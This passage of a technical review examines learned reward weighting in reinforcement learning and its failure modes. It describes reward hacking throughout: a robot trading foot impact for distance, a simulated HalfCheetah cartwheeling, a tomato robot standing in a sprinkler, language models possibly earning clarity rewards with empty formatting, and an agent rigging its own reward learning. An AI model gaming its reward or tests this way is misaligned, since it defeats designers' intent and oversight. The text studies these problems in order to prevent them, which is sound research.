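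The comparison gives every method a final run of the same length but leaves out the steps used in the search. In most settings, the final run takes 2.05 million steps. The search consists of a diagnostic run, six trial rewards and fourteen short branches, which together take about 11 million more steps, enough for five more runs of the baseline. The potentials depend on a memory of the attempt that is not part of the agents' state, so Wu and colleagues don't claim that the best policy stays the same.

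### Adjusting weights while training language models

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning face the same weighting problem. They may want answers that are correct, short and clearly laid out, with a separate reward for each. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, adjust the weights during training with the rule

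$$w_i\leftarrow\frac{w_i\,e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\,e^{\eta I_k/\mu}},\qquad I_i=\nabla J_i\cdot\sum_k\nabla J_k$$

where $J_i$ is the return for reward $i$, and $\eta$ and $\mu$ control how fast the weights move. A reward gains weight if learning it also improves the others, or if the model still has much to learn about it.

Raising $w_i$ slightly pushes the next update further along $\nabla J_i$, which changes the sum of all the returns in proportion to $I_i$. So $I_i$ is proportional to the outer gradient estimated from a single inner update, with the unweighted sum of the same rewards as the outer objective. Because there is no separate task criterion, nothing in the rule would lower the clarity reward's weight if a model could earn that reward with empty formatting.

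The main tests trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics problems. The table shows results with GRPO, a common learning algorithm that samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The last row comes from another experiment in the same paper that used a constant learning rate.

| Weights | Correct answers | Length in tokens | Clarity |
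|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, favouring accuracy | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| Fixed, equal | 83.0% | 861 | 0.960 |
| Fixed, favouring short and clear answers | 83.5% | 842 | 0.950 |
| Adjusted during training | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| Fixed, favouring short and clear answers, constant learning rate | 83.7% | 650 | 0.970 |

The adjusted weights made answers about 22 per cent shorter than fixed weights did under the same settings, with no loss of accuracy. This is the best-supported result for this kind of method, and Lu and colleagues found similar patterns with other datasets and models. But the last row shows that fixed weights did almost exactly as well with a different learning rate. The method may save a developer from tuning the weights, but these figures don't show that it beats well-tuned fixed weights. It also helped little with two other 8-billion-parameter models, for which shorter answers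 were less accurate.

Other methods use no outer objective. GRPO scores each answer by how far its total reward is above or below the group's average, divided by the spread of the group's totals. This can hide useful differences. If one group has totals of 0 and 1 and another has totals of 0 and 2, the better answer gets the same credit in both, even though it earned two rewards in the second group. *GDPO* (2026) avoids this by rescaling each reward separately before adding them up.

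*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) goes further and sets each weight in proportion to the reward's standard deviation divided by its mean, recalculated for each batch of answers. A reward that nearly every answer earns therefore gets little weight. For a reward of 0 or 1 that a share $p$ of answers earn, the ratio is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is about 0.1 when 99 per cent of answers earn the reward and about 10 when 1 per cent do. The rule doesn't distinguish rewards that are hard to earn from rewards that are useless. A reward given by coin toss would keep a ratio of about 1 throughout training, while useful rewards would lose weight as the model learned to earn them. In tests of software tool use, the method raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points.

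Changing the weights doesn't always change the behaviour as intended. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained language models to write process models, formal descriptions of how an organisation carries out a procedure. Giving one quality more weight did not steer a Llama model towards it and only partly steered a Qwen model. A weighting of 3:1:1 seems to have made training unstable. An outer loop would work poorly in such a case too, because it can only use weights that have a consistent effect.

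### Choosing a method

Most of these methods rely on the task criterion to decide which reward is better, so they are only as good as that criterion. A designer who doubts it needs a different approach, such as inverse reward design, which treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wants. The table compares the methods for a designer who has a criterion, with budgets measured in normal training runs.

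| Method | Trust needed in the criterion | Heuristics it suits | Training budget | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | High, since the best policy for the task reward stays the best, faults included | Any number, if each depends only on the state | 1 | Best policy unchanged, if the potentials are fixed and end at zero |
| HEPO | Moderate, since the heuristics keep counting | Any number, if their proportions are roughly right | 1, with two policies in memory | None for the final policy |
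| Bi-level weighting by gradient | High, and the score must respond to small changes | A few, with good starting weights | 1, plus the outer gradient | Outer gradient shrinks to zero, under the assumptions of *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* |
| MORSE | High, but a pass-or-fail score is enough | Up to nine tested, with known signs | 1 long run, or more if good weights are rare | None |
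| ORSO | High | 4 to 16 complete rewards, or up to 96 with D³RB | 5 to 15 | Limited regret, if one candidate leads throughout |
| Rewards written by a language model | Very high, since the search picks the best of many scores | None needed | 80 to 512 in the RF-Agent tests | None |
| Adjusted weights for language models | No separate criterion, so every reward must be sound | Two or three tested | 1 | None that the result is what the developer wants |

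## Failures the task criterion cannot see

The main objection to bi-level weighting is that the task criterion may itself be incomplete. The argument has four premises:

1. The outer loop corrects the heuristics only by reference to the criterion.
2. Somebody writes the criterion by hand, just as somebody writes the heuristics.
3. Whatever the criterion omits has no price in either loop.
4. A better search can therefore find policies that pass the criterion but are worse by the designer's own standard.

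The claim about the outer loop is true by definition. Hu and colleagues even call the task reward the "true reward", which is harmless in a benchmark where nothing else matters. People write the task criterion too, though they may find it easier to get right than a heuristic.

Heuristics can penalise behaviour that the task criterion ignores. If the designer lists low foot impact as a heuristic, the inner loop penalises hard impacts even if the criterion doesn't measure them. But the outer loop will reduce that heuristic's weight whenever doing so raises the success rate. Only effects that both the criterion and the heuristics omit, such as a robot's noise, go entirely unpenalised.

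A criterion can also effectively omit a requirement by measuring it badly. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) counts both missing requirements and wrongly assessed ones as errors in a proxy. For example, a torque limit that no policy could exceed has the same effect as no limit.

### A robot that lands too hard

A hypothetical robot can help show whether a better search can do harm. The robot can stand still, run gently or run hard, and its designer values distance minus torque minus foot impact. The heuristic rewards are for distance and low torque, and the task criterion requires a distance of at least 5 and a torque of at most 3.

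| Behaviour | Distance | Torque | Foot impact | Value to the designer | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Run gently | 5 | 2 | 0 | 3 | Yes |
| Run hard | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 | Yes |

Write $w_d$ for the weight on distance and $w_\tau$ for the weight on low torque. Both runs earn the same task reward, so the combined return of the hard run exceeds that of the gentle one by

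$$(6w_d-2w_\tau)-(5w_d-2w_\tau)=w_d$$

Every positive weight on distance therefore favours the hard run, whatever the weight on torque. The robot meets the task criterion every time, so the outer loop has no error to correct.

Some weights do select the gentle run. With 1 on the task, −0.1 on distance and 0 on torque, the gentle run returns 0.5, the hard run 0.4 and standing still 0. But the outer loop doesn't favour these weights, because they don't raise the success rate. State-dependent weights don't solve this problem. They widen what the combined reward can express, and might reward speed less just before a foot lands, but the outer loop still chooses them by success rate.

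If the designer adds a heuristic for low impact, with weight $w_i$, the advantage of the hard run becomes $w_d-3w_i$, so the gentle run wins when $w_i$ is more than a third of $w_d$. This is true if all the weights start at 1, and in five out of six cases if they are drawn at random between 0 and 1. Since both runs pass the task criterion, the outer loop would not change these weights.

That changes if the distance varies between attempts. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the gentle run passes only half the time, because its average lies exactly on the limit, while the hard run passes 98 per cent of the time. The outer loop can then raise the success rate by lowering the impact weight until the hard run earns more reward than the gentle one. The designer would be better off with a weaker search that never found the hard run.

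*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them. If the proxy omits at least one attribute and the optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. The loss can be arbitrarily large if the omitted attributes can fall far enough and going too far in any direction is either impossible or undesirable.

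The proof assumes that the proxy keeps rising with every attribute it includes. A pass-or-fail criterion doesn't meet this assumption, since the robot gains nothing by running past 5. But the inner loop trains on a weighted sum that keeps rising with distance, so it can keep trading impact for distance after the robot has met the criterion.

Stronger optimisation can also produce behaviour that nobody anticipated when writing the criterion. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) cites a HalfCheetah that learned to cartwheel and did so much better than earlier policies that it broke the simulator. The cartwheeling policy would have passed a criterion based only on distance.

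### The nine terms of the robot dog

Xie and colleagues use nine heuristics for their robot dog, but their task criterion has only three conditions. The dog must stay upright until the end of the attempt, follow the commanded velocity with an error below 0.22, and keep its action rate below 40. The action rate measures how much the motor commands change from one step to the next.

| Heuristic | Size of hand-tuned weight | In the criterion? |
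|---|---|---|
| Follow the commanded velocity | 1.5 | Yes |
| Follow the commanded turning rate | 0.75 | Unclear |
| Avoid bouncing | 2 | No |
| Avoid rolling and pitching | 0.05 | No |
| Low joint torque | 0.0002 | No |
| Low joint acceleration | 0.00000025 | No |
| Low action rate | 0.01 | Yes |
| Keep the feet in the air for longer | 0.25 | No |
| Keep the body level | 2.5 | No |

At least six of the nine terms therefore count in the outer loop only as far as they help the dog pass. The dog fails if it tilts far enough to fall, but it can pass while leaning slightly or shuffling its feet.

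The dog probably doesn't need these terms to meet the task criterion. Xie and colleagues ran a shorter version of the task with the same criterion and only two heuristics, for velocity and action rate. MORSE did about as well on that version as the hand-tuned weights.

It is hard to predict what the dog would lose. If the initial weights are drawn at random between 0 and 1, the tilt penalty will be weaker relative to the velocity-tracking reward than in the hand-tuned version about 70 per cent of the time. The torque penalty would almost always be far stronger. The dog might therefore learn to lean more but strain its motors less.

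One way to check for harm would be to compare tilt, torque and air time under learned and hand-tuned weights, using only the attempts that pass. If policies trained with the learned weights leaned more or used more torque at the same success rate, the search would have weakened something the original designer included terms to protect. Some of the terms may have been there only to help the dog learn, and losing those would do no harm. Foot impact would need its own measurement, because none of the nine terms covers it.

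Xie and colleagues report only success rates for the trained policies, so their results neither show nor rule out this harm. For the dog, matching the hand-tuned weights means only that the policy meets the three conditions about as often as one trained with those weights.

### When one reward can replace another

Skalse and colleagues ask when a proxy is safe to optimise at all. They call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ exists for which

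$$J_1(\pi)<J_1(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi)>J_2(\pi')$$

where $J_1$ and $J_2$ are the returns under the two rewards. The gentle and hard runs are such a pair for the designer's standard and any combined reward with a positive weight on distance.

Their main theorem covers environments with finitely many states and actions. It assumes that the set of available policies includes at least one around which every small enough change to the action probabilities is also allowed. Under this assumption, two rewards that each distinguish between some of the available policies are unhackable only if they rank all of them identically.

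The reason is that a return is linear in how often the policy takes each action in each state. If two linear functions don't increase in the same direction, moving in some other direction will raise one and lower the other. Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because those sets still have volume.

This condition is very demanding for a weighted sum. Constant weights on distance and torque can match the designer's ranking only if impact is irrelevant or is determined by distance and torque in every policy. The criterion meets the same condition for the three behaviours in the table, because the designer never ranks a failing behaviour above a passing one. But it no longer does if the robot may toss a coin at the start of each attempt to decide whether to run gently or stand still. The robot then passes half the time and is worth 1.5 to the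 designer on average, while the hard run always passes and is worth 1, so the criterion ranks the hard run first and the designer ranks it second.

The outlook is better for a short, fixed list of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that such a list always has an unhackable reward that ranks the policies differently from the designer's, for example by treating some of them as equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result slightly by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. The visit counts of two policies always lie on one line, and a reward that separates the two can only agree with the designer's order or reverse it.

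A pass-or-fail test can be a safe simplification of this kind, but only for the behaviours on the list. Suppose training produces a slow walk with a distance of 4, a torque of 1 and no impact. It fails the test, even though the designer would value it at 3, more than the hard run.

Skalse and colleagues also show when an omission is harmless. If three rooms matter equally, rewarding a cleaning robot for cleaning two of them is unhackable. Rewarding it for only the attic is hackable, because that reward ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms together. Roughly, everything left out must matter less in total than any single thing that the reward includes. The running example fails this condition, because the hard run's extra impact of 3 outweighs its extra distance of 1.

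Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. It treats a proxy's low score for a good policy as a problem, even if training would never have found that policy. Hackable rewards also don't always lead to hacking, and *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that we can't tell from hackability alone whether the resulting policy helps or harms. The theorem is a good reason not to call any learned combination safe in general, but we can't use it to predict how a particular robot will behave.

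### How far to trust a correlated reward

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a less strict definition, which starts from a base policy that already behaves acceptably. The proxy only has to correlate with the true reward in the situations that this policy encounters. Under this definition, reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy earns.

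Their theorem limits the damage. Let $r$ be the correlation, and let $x$ be how much the new policy improves the proxy, in standard deviations of the proxy under the base policy. The improvement in true reward, measured in its own standard deviations, is then at least

$$\frac{1}{r}\Big(x-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ measures how much the two policies differ in the states they visit and the actions they take there. With a correlation of 0.8 and $\chi^2=1$, the proxy must improve by more than 0.6 standard deviations before the theorem guarantees any improvement in the true reward. With $\chi^2=100$, the threshold rises to 6 standard deviations. The theorem gives no guarantee if the new policy does anything that the base policy never does.

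This suggests adding a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues tried it in five environments, including three of Pan and colleagues' simulations. In the tomato grid, the proxy also rewards the robot for standing in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. The table shows the median true reward over five runs.

| Environment | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | Trained on true reward |
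|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Optimising the proxy alone produced a worse policy than the base policy in all five tasks, while adding the penalty produced a better one. But these results use the best penalty strength, which would be hard to choose for a designer who can't measure the true reward. The insulin task also shows how much depends on which reward researchers treat as the true one. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and cost as the true reward, and Laidlaw and colleagues roughly swapped them.

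By the theorem, good weights in a weighted sum can help by raising the correlation, but they can't make large changes in behaviour safe. MORSE doesn't stay near any base policy, since it resets the policy whenever it jumps to new weights. A designer who already has an acceptable gait could add the penalty to the inner loop. Estimating the correlation would still require some measure of the full standard, such as people's scores for a sample of attempts.

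Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy for the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In five environments, this gave better worst-case returns than the method of Laidlaw and colleagues. One version assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, which is close to the bi-level setting. This version protects against wrong weights on those features, but if impact isn't one of them, the worst-case reward leaves it out.

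The harm from over-optimisation also depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by a very large amount. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that if the gap between them has a long tail, so that extreme gaps are relatively common, pushing the measure higher can work against the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that the goal and the gap are independent. It finds that dependence does not change the kind of effect if both have short tails, and gives an example of over-optimisation when only the gap has a long tail.

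This is a reason to cap each heuristic in a weighted sum. The dog's velocity reward is capped because it peaks at the commanded velocity and falls beyond it, but HalfCheetah's speed reward has no cap. A cap reduces the incentive for extreme behaviour, but a policy can still earn the full capped reward while landing hard.

Stopping early is another option. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, across a family of policies that optimise one fixed proxy more and more strongly, the true reward changes direction at most once, provided it is bounded and certain regularity conditions hold. A designer could then find the best stopping point with a few measurements of the true reward. The theorem doesn't cover an outer loop that keeps changing the combined reward.

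### How much a criterion would have to contain

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information about the designer's wishes a reward must contain before an extremely capable agent can safely maximise it. The reward depends only on outcomes, as a task criterion usually does. They prove that the number of bits is at least

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(v\log_2\frac{v}{q}+(1-v)\log_2\frac{1-v}{1-q}\right)$$

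Here $p$ is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, for whichever outcome is easiest, $v$ is the lowest average value that counts as safe, and $q$ is roughly the value to expect from maximising an unrelated reward. If $p$ is one in a million, $v$ is 0.5 and $q$ is 0.01, the bound is about 2.3 million bits. Two thresholds stored as 32-bit numbers contain 64 bits, plus whatever it takes to describe what they measure. Learning the weights adds no information, because the outer loop computes them from the simulator and what the designer already supplied.

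The proof assumes that the agent optimises perfectly, that the value of an outcome is independent of what the agent can bring about, and that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. The last assumption is false for a robot, since two gaits that differ by a millimetre are about equally good. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the bound can stay as large. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a reward with very little information can lead to better results than doing nothing, if the agent optimises it only weakly.

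They note that most known cases of reward hacking are benign and that designers can usually patch them. For a robot in a simulator, the theorem therefore gives us reason to expect an incomplete criterion, but little reason to expect a catastrophe.

### Limits and monitors

The best reply to the objection is that a success test, like the one for the two-metre task, is often easier to write than a dense reward. A test that gives one point at the end of an attempt leaves no bonus for the robot to collect repeatedly, and its conditions need no weights. This avoids several common faults of hand-written rewards, but not missing terms. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues, by contrast, that a pass-or-fail check creates blind spots by giving very different behaviours the same score.

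Manual tuning makes these failures easier to notice. A designer who watches the robot after every run will probably notice that it stamps its feet, even if they hadn't considered impact beforehand. With an automatic outer loop, the designer watches far fewer runs, so they should at least watch the final policy, add any missing condition to the task criterion and run the search again.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model supports this. They prove that a person who keeps updating an incomplete proxy can get steady improvement, provided that the proxy always includes what matters most at the time. The proof also assumes that the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react.

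If the designer of the running robot adds a condition that limits impact to at most 1, the hard run fails and the gentle run still passes. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints merely shift the difficulty from writing a reward to writing the constraints. That is true, but an engineer may already know what force a foot can withstand, just as they may know a motor's rated torque.

The designer can also turn heuristics that the criterion ignores into limits. The simulator already computes all nine of the dog's terms, so the designer could record each term's usual range under a trusted policy and require new policies to stay within it. However, each added limit makes success rarer. A good policy that meets each of nine independent limits 95 per cent of the time meets all nine in 63 per cent of attempts.

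Some of the terms may work better as monitors, which the designer records but the search never uses. A rise in tilt while the success rate holds steady would then be a warning. Once the outer loop selects policies by their tilt, tilt becomes part of the criterion and is no longer an independent check.

Human feedback can also supply what the written reward lacks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this feedback to correct a proxy reward. It proves that, under its assumptions, the best policy for the repaired reward is at least as good as a chosen reference policy.

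### The written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) assumes that the written reward is probably incomplete, and treats it as evidence of what the designer wants instead of as a definition. In the paper's example, an engineer rewards a robot for reaching a target quickly and for preferring dirt paths to grass. She tests it only on dirt and grass. The robot later drives into lava, which her reward doesn't penalise.

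Their method assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that work well in the environment she has in mind. If $w^*$ are the weights she really wants and $\tilde w$ the weights she writes, then

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^*\!\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ lists how much of each feature (dirt, grass, lava and so on) the robot meets on average in that environment when it follows $\tilde w$. The number $\beta$ measures how reliable the designer is. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to work back from the written weights to the intended ones. As there was no lava in the tests, its entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero, and Alice's reward is equally likely whatever she thinks of lava. The robot therefore remains uncertain about it.

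A robot that is uncertain about the reward for lava may still cross it. Suppose a short cut takes three steps, two of them across lava, a detour takes seven, and each step scores −1. The robot considers −10, 0 and 10 equally likely as the extra reward for a step on lava. On average the short cut scores −3, against −7 for the detour. In the worst case it scores −23, so a robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists other ways to be cautious, such as comparing each state's reward with that of a familiar reference point. Any of them could also keep a robot away from unfamiliar ground that is safe.

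Learned weights suit this method well because the outer loop chose them for their performance in the training environment. The method could help a robot dog that trained on flat floors and then meets stairs, if its features distinguish stairs from flat floors. It would not help with foot impact, which was present throughout training. If the designer's reward produced hard landings in the simulator and she kept it anyway, the method would treat her choice as evidence that she doesn't mind them.

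## Weights that work only in the setting that chose them

Even if the criterion is complete, so that the designer would accept any policy that passes it, the chosen weights can mislead because the outer loop tested them with only a few random seeds, one learner and one simulated environment. A designer who reuses the weights usually changes at least one of these.

### Lucky weights

Suppose a search tries 50 settings of the weights and scores each on 20 attempts. Every setting leads to a policy with a true success rate of 0.6. The chance that one of these policies passes at least 17 of its 20 attempts is

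$$q=\sum_{k=17}^{20}\binom{20}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{20-k}\approx 0.016$$

and the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

$$1-(1-q)^{50}\approx 0.55$$

The best setting will therefore appear to score 0.85 or more in over half of such searches, even though it is no better than the rest. Its average score is about 0.83.

The designer can expose the error by running the winning policy on 200 fresh attempts. The standard error is then $\sqrt{0.6\times0.4/200}\approx0.035$, so the new score will nearly always be between 0.53 and 0.67. It has to exclude the original 20 attempts, because the search picked the policy for doing well on them. Scoring all 50 settings on 200 attempts each would also help, since the best would appear to score about 0.68, but that takes 10,000 attempts instead of 1,200.

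Lucky scores can also affect the search while it runs. If a stalled policy in MORSE has a true success rate of 0.6 but a measured rate of 0.85, the chance of a jump to new weights falls from 40 to 15 per cent.

Testing the same policy again can't show whether its training run was lucky. Some weights may produce a good policy in only half of all training runs. If the search happened to get a good run, 200 more attempts with that policy will confirm that it is good, which is enough for a designer who only wants that policy. A designer who wants to reuse the weights needs to test them in new training runs. If half of all runs fail, there is only about a 3 per cent chance that five new ones will all succeed.

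Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, measured this effect following a plan registered before the search began. The rewards gave an agent in a grid world a bonus for four kinds of event: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping it, and changing the state of a door or opening a box. Each kind of event had a weight and two other parameters, which set how quickly repetition depleted its bonus and how quickly the bonus recovered. CMA-ES and random search each tried 120 such rewards, training three agents per reward on each of two tasks. The score was the agents' average success rate over all of training.

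Metoyer then retrained agents on each method's three best rewards, using ten new seeds per task. The scores of all three CMA-ES rewards fell by 0.10 to 0.18, while those of all three random-search rewards rose by 0.02 to 0.11. This reversed the ranking from the search, where every one of these CMA-ES rewards had scored above every random-search one. Lucky selection explains the falls but not the rises, which Metoyer thinks may come from differences between the sets of seeds.

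The best reward from each method then had a final test on 20 more seeds per task. The last column below averages the published results for the two tasks.

| Reward chosen by | Score in the search | Ten fresh seeds | Twenty more seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 | 0.593 |
| Random search | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.581 |

The random-search reward had looked better on the ten fresh seeds, but its lead disappeared in the final test. Those ten seeds had also been used to pick the winner, so they were no longer fully independent.

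### Fit to the learner

Gupta and colleagues prove that a learned reward can make up for two common faults in the learner itself.

One fault concerns time. The exact gradient of a discounted return multiplies the update for step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, so late actions count for less. Popular policy-gradient methods leave this factor out, which can lead to worse policies. Gupta and colleagues show that a suitable reward makes the incomplete update equal to the exact one on average. In their proof, the learner's own discount factor is 0 and the reward is

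$$r(s,a)=q^\pi(s,a)\,\frac{d^\pi_\gamma(s,a)}{\bar d^\pi(s,a)}$$

Here $q^\pi$ is the long-run task return after the action, $\bar d^\pi$ is how often the current policy takes that action in that state, and $d^\pi_\gamma$ is the same count with later visits discounted. With $\gamma=0.99$, the fraction is about 0.37 for a state the agent always reaches at step 100. The reward therefore includes the factor that the learner left out.

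The other fault arises when a learner reuses attempts recorded under an earlier policy. It should reweight them by how likely the current policy is to take the same actions, but these corrections are noisy, so many learners drop most of them. Here too, the reward can supply the correction, if the fraction's denominator counts visits under the earlier policy. For example, if the earlier policy reached a state in half of its attempts and the current one reaches it in a tenth, the reward there shrinks to a fifth, ignoring discounting.

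Both corrections help the learner they were made for but can harm others. A learner that already multiplies rewards by $0.99^t$ would discount step 100 twice, leaving about 13 per cent of that step's reward. A learner that uses only fresh data doesn't need the reward to shrink.

A change of discount factor can do much more damage. Suppose the goal is worth 100 and ends the attempt, and the reward for each action is its long-run value at $\gamma=0.99$. An agent next to the goal gets 100 for entering it and 98 for stepping back. With a discount factor of 0, the agent compares only these two rewards, so it enters. With a discount factor of 0.99, it also counts future rewards. Stepping back and forth gives rewards of 98 and 99 in turn, for a discounted total of about 9,850 if the attempt never ends, so the agent never enters the goal.

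The theorems prove only that such rewards exist. Gupta and colleagues add that the reward function must be able to represent the correction and the outer loop must be able to identify it. A few constant weights on speed and torque could rarely represent it, but state-dependent weights with a free term might come close, so they need more careful checking. Both formulas also depend on the current policy, so the right correction changes during training, and one that suits a trained policy may not suit a policy that starts from scratch.

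McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, use the term "relearning failure" for cases where a learned reward can't train a new policy. They produced these failures in small grid-like problems and in continuous control, using rewards learned from preferences between behaviours. The severity depended on the design of the reward model and on the recorded behaviour it learned from. They recommend training a new policy on the learned reward as a standard test, because a good score for the policy trained alongside the reward can hide the problem.

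Whether a reward works can also depend on training length. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that its repaired rewards mostly worked for new policies with new seeds. But in a glucose-monitoring task, the policy got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair, although longer training helped in an epidemic task. The paper recommends keeping the original training length. This is sensible if the designer only needs one more policy, but it means the reward is fitted to a particular number of training steps.

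*Meta-Learning and Synthetic Data for Automated Pretraining and Finetuning* (2025) tested reward networks on learners that were not used to produce them. In one test, it learned rewards with one algorithm, TD3, and reused them with another, PPO. The new learners generally trained efficiently. But with some versions of the reward in CartPole and Cliff Walking, a small grid task, agents learned good policies and then lost them, which a designer who stopped training at the best score would have missed.

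Dierkes and colleagues found that in Lunar Lander, the best weight on distance depended strongly on the learner's settings, the best weights on velocity depended on them less, and the best weight on tilting hardly at all. A designer who changes the settings should therefore recheck the distance weight first. Booth and colleagues' work on hand-written rewards suggests that changing the algorithm can matter just as much.

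### Fit to the training environment

The robot that can stand still, walk or sprint shows how weights can fail when the environment changes. With its other weights at 1, it walks at any torque weight between 0.56 and 2.5, so the outer loop gives torque weights of 1 and 2 the same perfect score.

Suppose the robot carries a load that raises every torque penalty by half, while walking still passes the criterion. This has the same effect as multiplying the torque weight by 1.5. If the weight was 1, it becomes 1.5 and the robot keeps walking, but if it was 2, it becomes 3 and a retrained robot stands still. Weights near the edge of the good range can therefore fail when the setting changes, and the success rate in training doesn't show where that edge is. The designer can look for it by raising and lowering each weight by half and retraining.

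Hu and colleagues ran an early test of reuse in CartPole by freezing the weights they had learned for the harmful heuristic and training a new policy with them. The new policy learned faster and better than policies trained while the weights were still changing, and it beat PPO trained on the task reward alone. This is good evidence against a relearning failure, because the final weights worked without the history that produced them. But the pole, the heuristic and the learner were unchanged, so the test doesn't show whether the weights would work in a new environment.

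Xie and colleagues tested their weights in a changed environment. They ran MORSE eight times on a simulated quadcopter, varying only the target position, and got eight sets of weights. They then used each set to train new policies from scratch in four PPO runs of 150 rounds, while also varying the quadcopter's mass and starting pose. These policies performed about as well as those trained with the hand-tuned reward.

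Xie and colleagues tested all eight sets instead of picking the best, so lucky selection can't explain the result. The two-stage approach is also practical, since the search takes place in the easier environment. But the test covers only one task with three heuristics, and it has no comparison with randomly drawn weights. If most weights work for this quadcopter, the result is little evidence that the search helped. The gradient-only method did worse on the same task, which suggests that some weights fail, but a direct comparison would settle the question with little extra work. They present the method as suitable for real robots, but they did not test it on one, and they did not try a second learner or a larger change, such as a damaged rotor.

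Metoyer's study is a harder test of transfer because it uses a different task, KeyCorridor, which has several rooms and closed doors. The two searches had used DoorKey, where the agent must find a key and open a door, and UnlockPickup, where it must also pick up a box. The table shows average success over training, with 20 agents in each case.

| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridor (new) | Agents that solved KeyCorridor |
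|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.286 | 0.003 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Bonus for novelty | 0.603 | 0.006 | 0.064 | 0 |
| Chosen by random search | 0.867 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0 |
| Chosen by CMA-ES | 0.837 | 0.349 | 0.457 | 4 |
| Hand-designed | 0.903 | 0.073 | 0.768 | 20 |

Both rewards found by the search helped on the new task, KeyCorridor, but the CMA-ES reward did clearly better, even though the two had performed about equally on the tasks used in the search. Rewards that score about the same in the outer loop may therefore transfer very differently.

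The hand-designed reward did best on KeyCorridor, but Metoyer had tailored it to that task. It rewarded only exploring, picking up keys and opening the locked door. The searched rewards gave a bonus for opening the first door of any kind, but not for opening later ones. Metoyer suggests that agents may have collected this bonus before they reached the locked door, but did not test this explanation.

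In another test, Metoyer added an action to DoorKey that had not existed during the search and that gave the agent all the remaining event rewards at once. Agents trained from scratch on the CMA-ES reward averaged 0.829 without this action and 0.136 with it, which is worse than agents trained on the task reward alone. The total event reward is capped, so an agent could have used the action once and then solved the task for nearly the highest possible return. Most agents never learned to do this, probably because the events no longer gave rewards that would guide them to the door.

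The criterion still measured success correctly in this failure, unlike in cases where the criterion is incomplete. Repeating the search with the extra action available could have ruled out the reward. Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search environment and searching over tasks that differ in structure.

### When the agent can influence its reward

Weights that change during training raise another concern. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that learns its reward function while trying to maximise it. In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as their goal. The reward is 10 for becoming a banker and 1 for becoming a doctor. If the child knows that the mother will say banker and the father will say doctor, the child can get the easier goal by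 asking the mother.

Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process riggable if the agent's behaviour can change the reward function it should expect to end up with. They prove that any riggable process can, after a suitable relabelling of the rewards, lead the agent to choose a policy that is certain to be worse than another under every reward function in question. For example, suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because $10-1=9$ is more than the 1 point from medicine.

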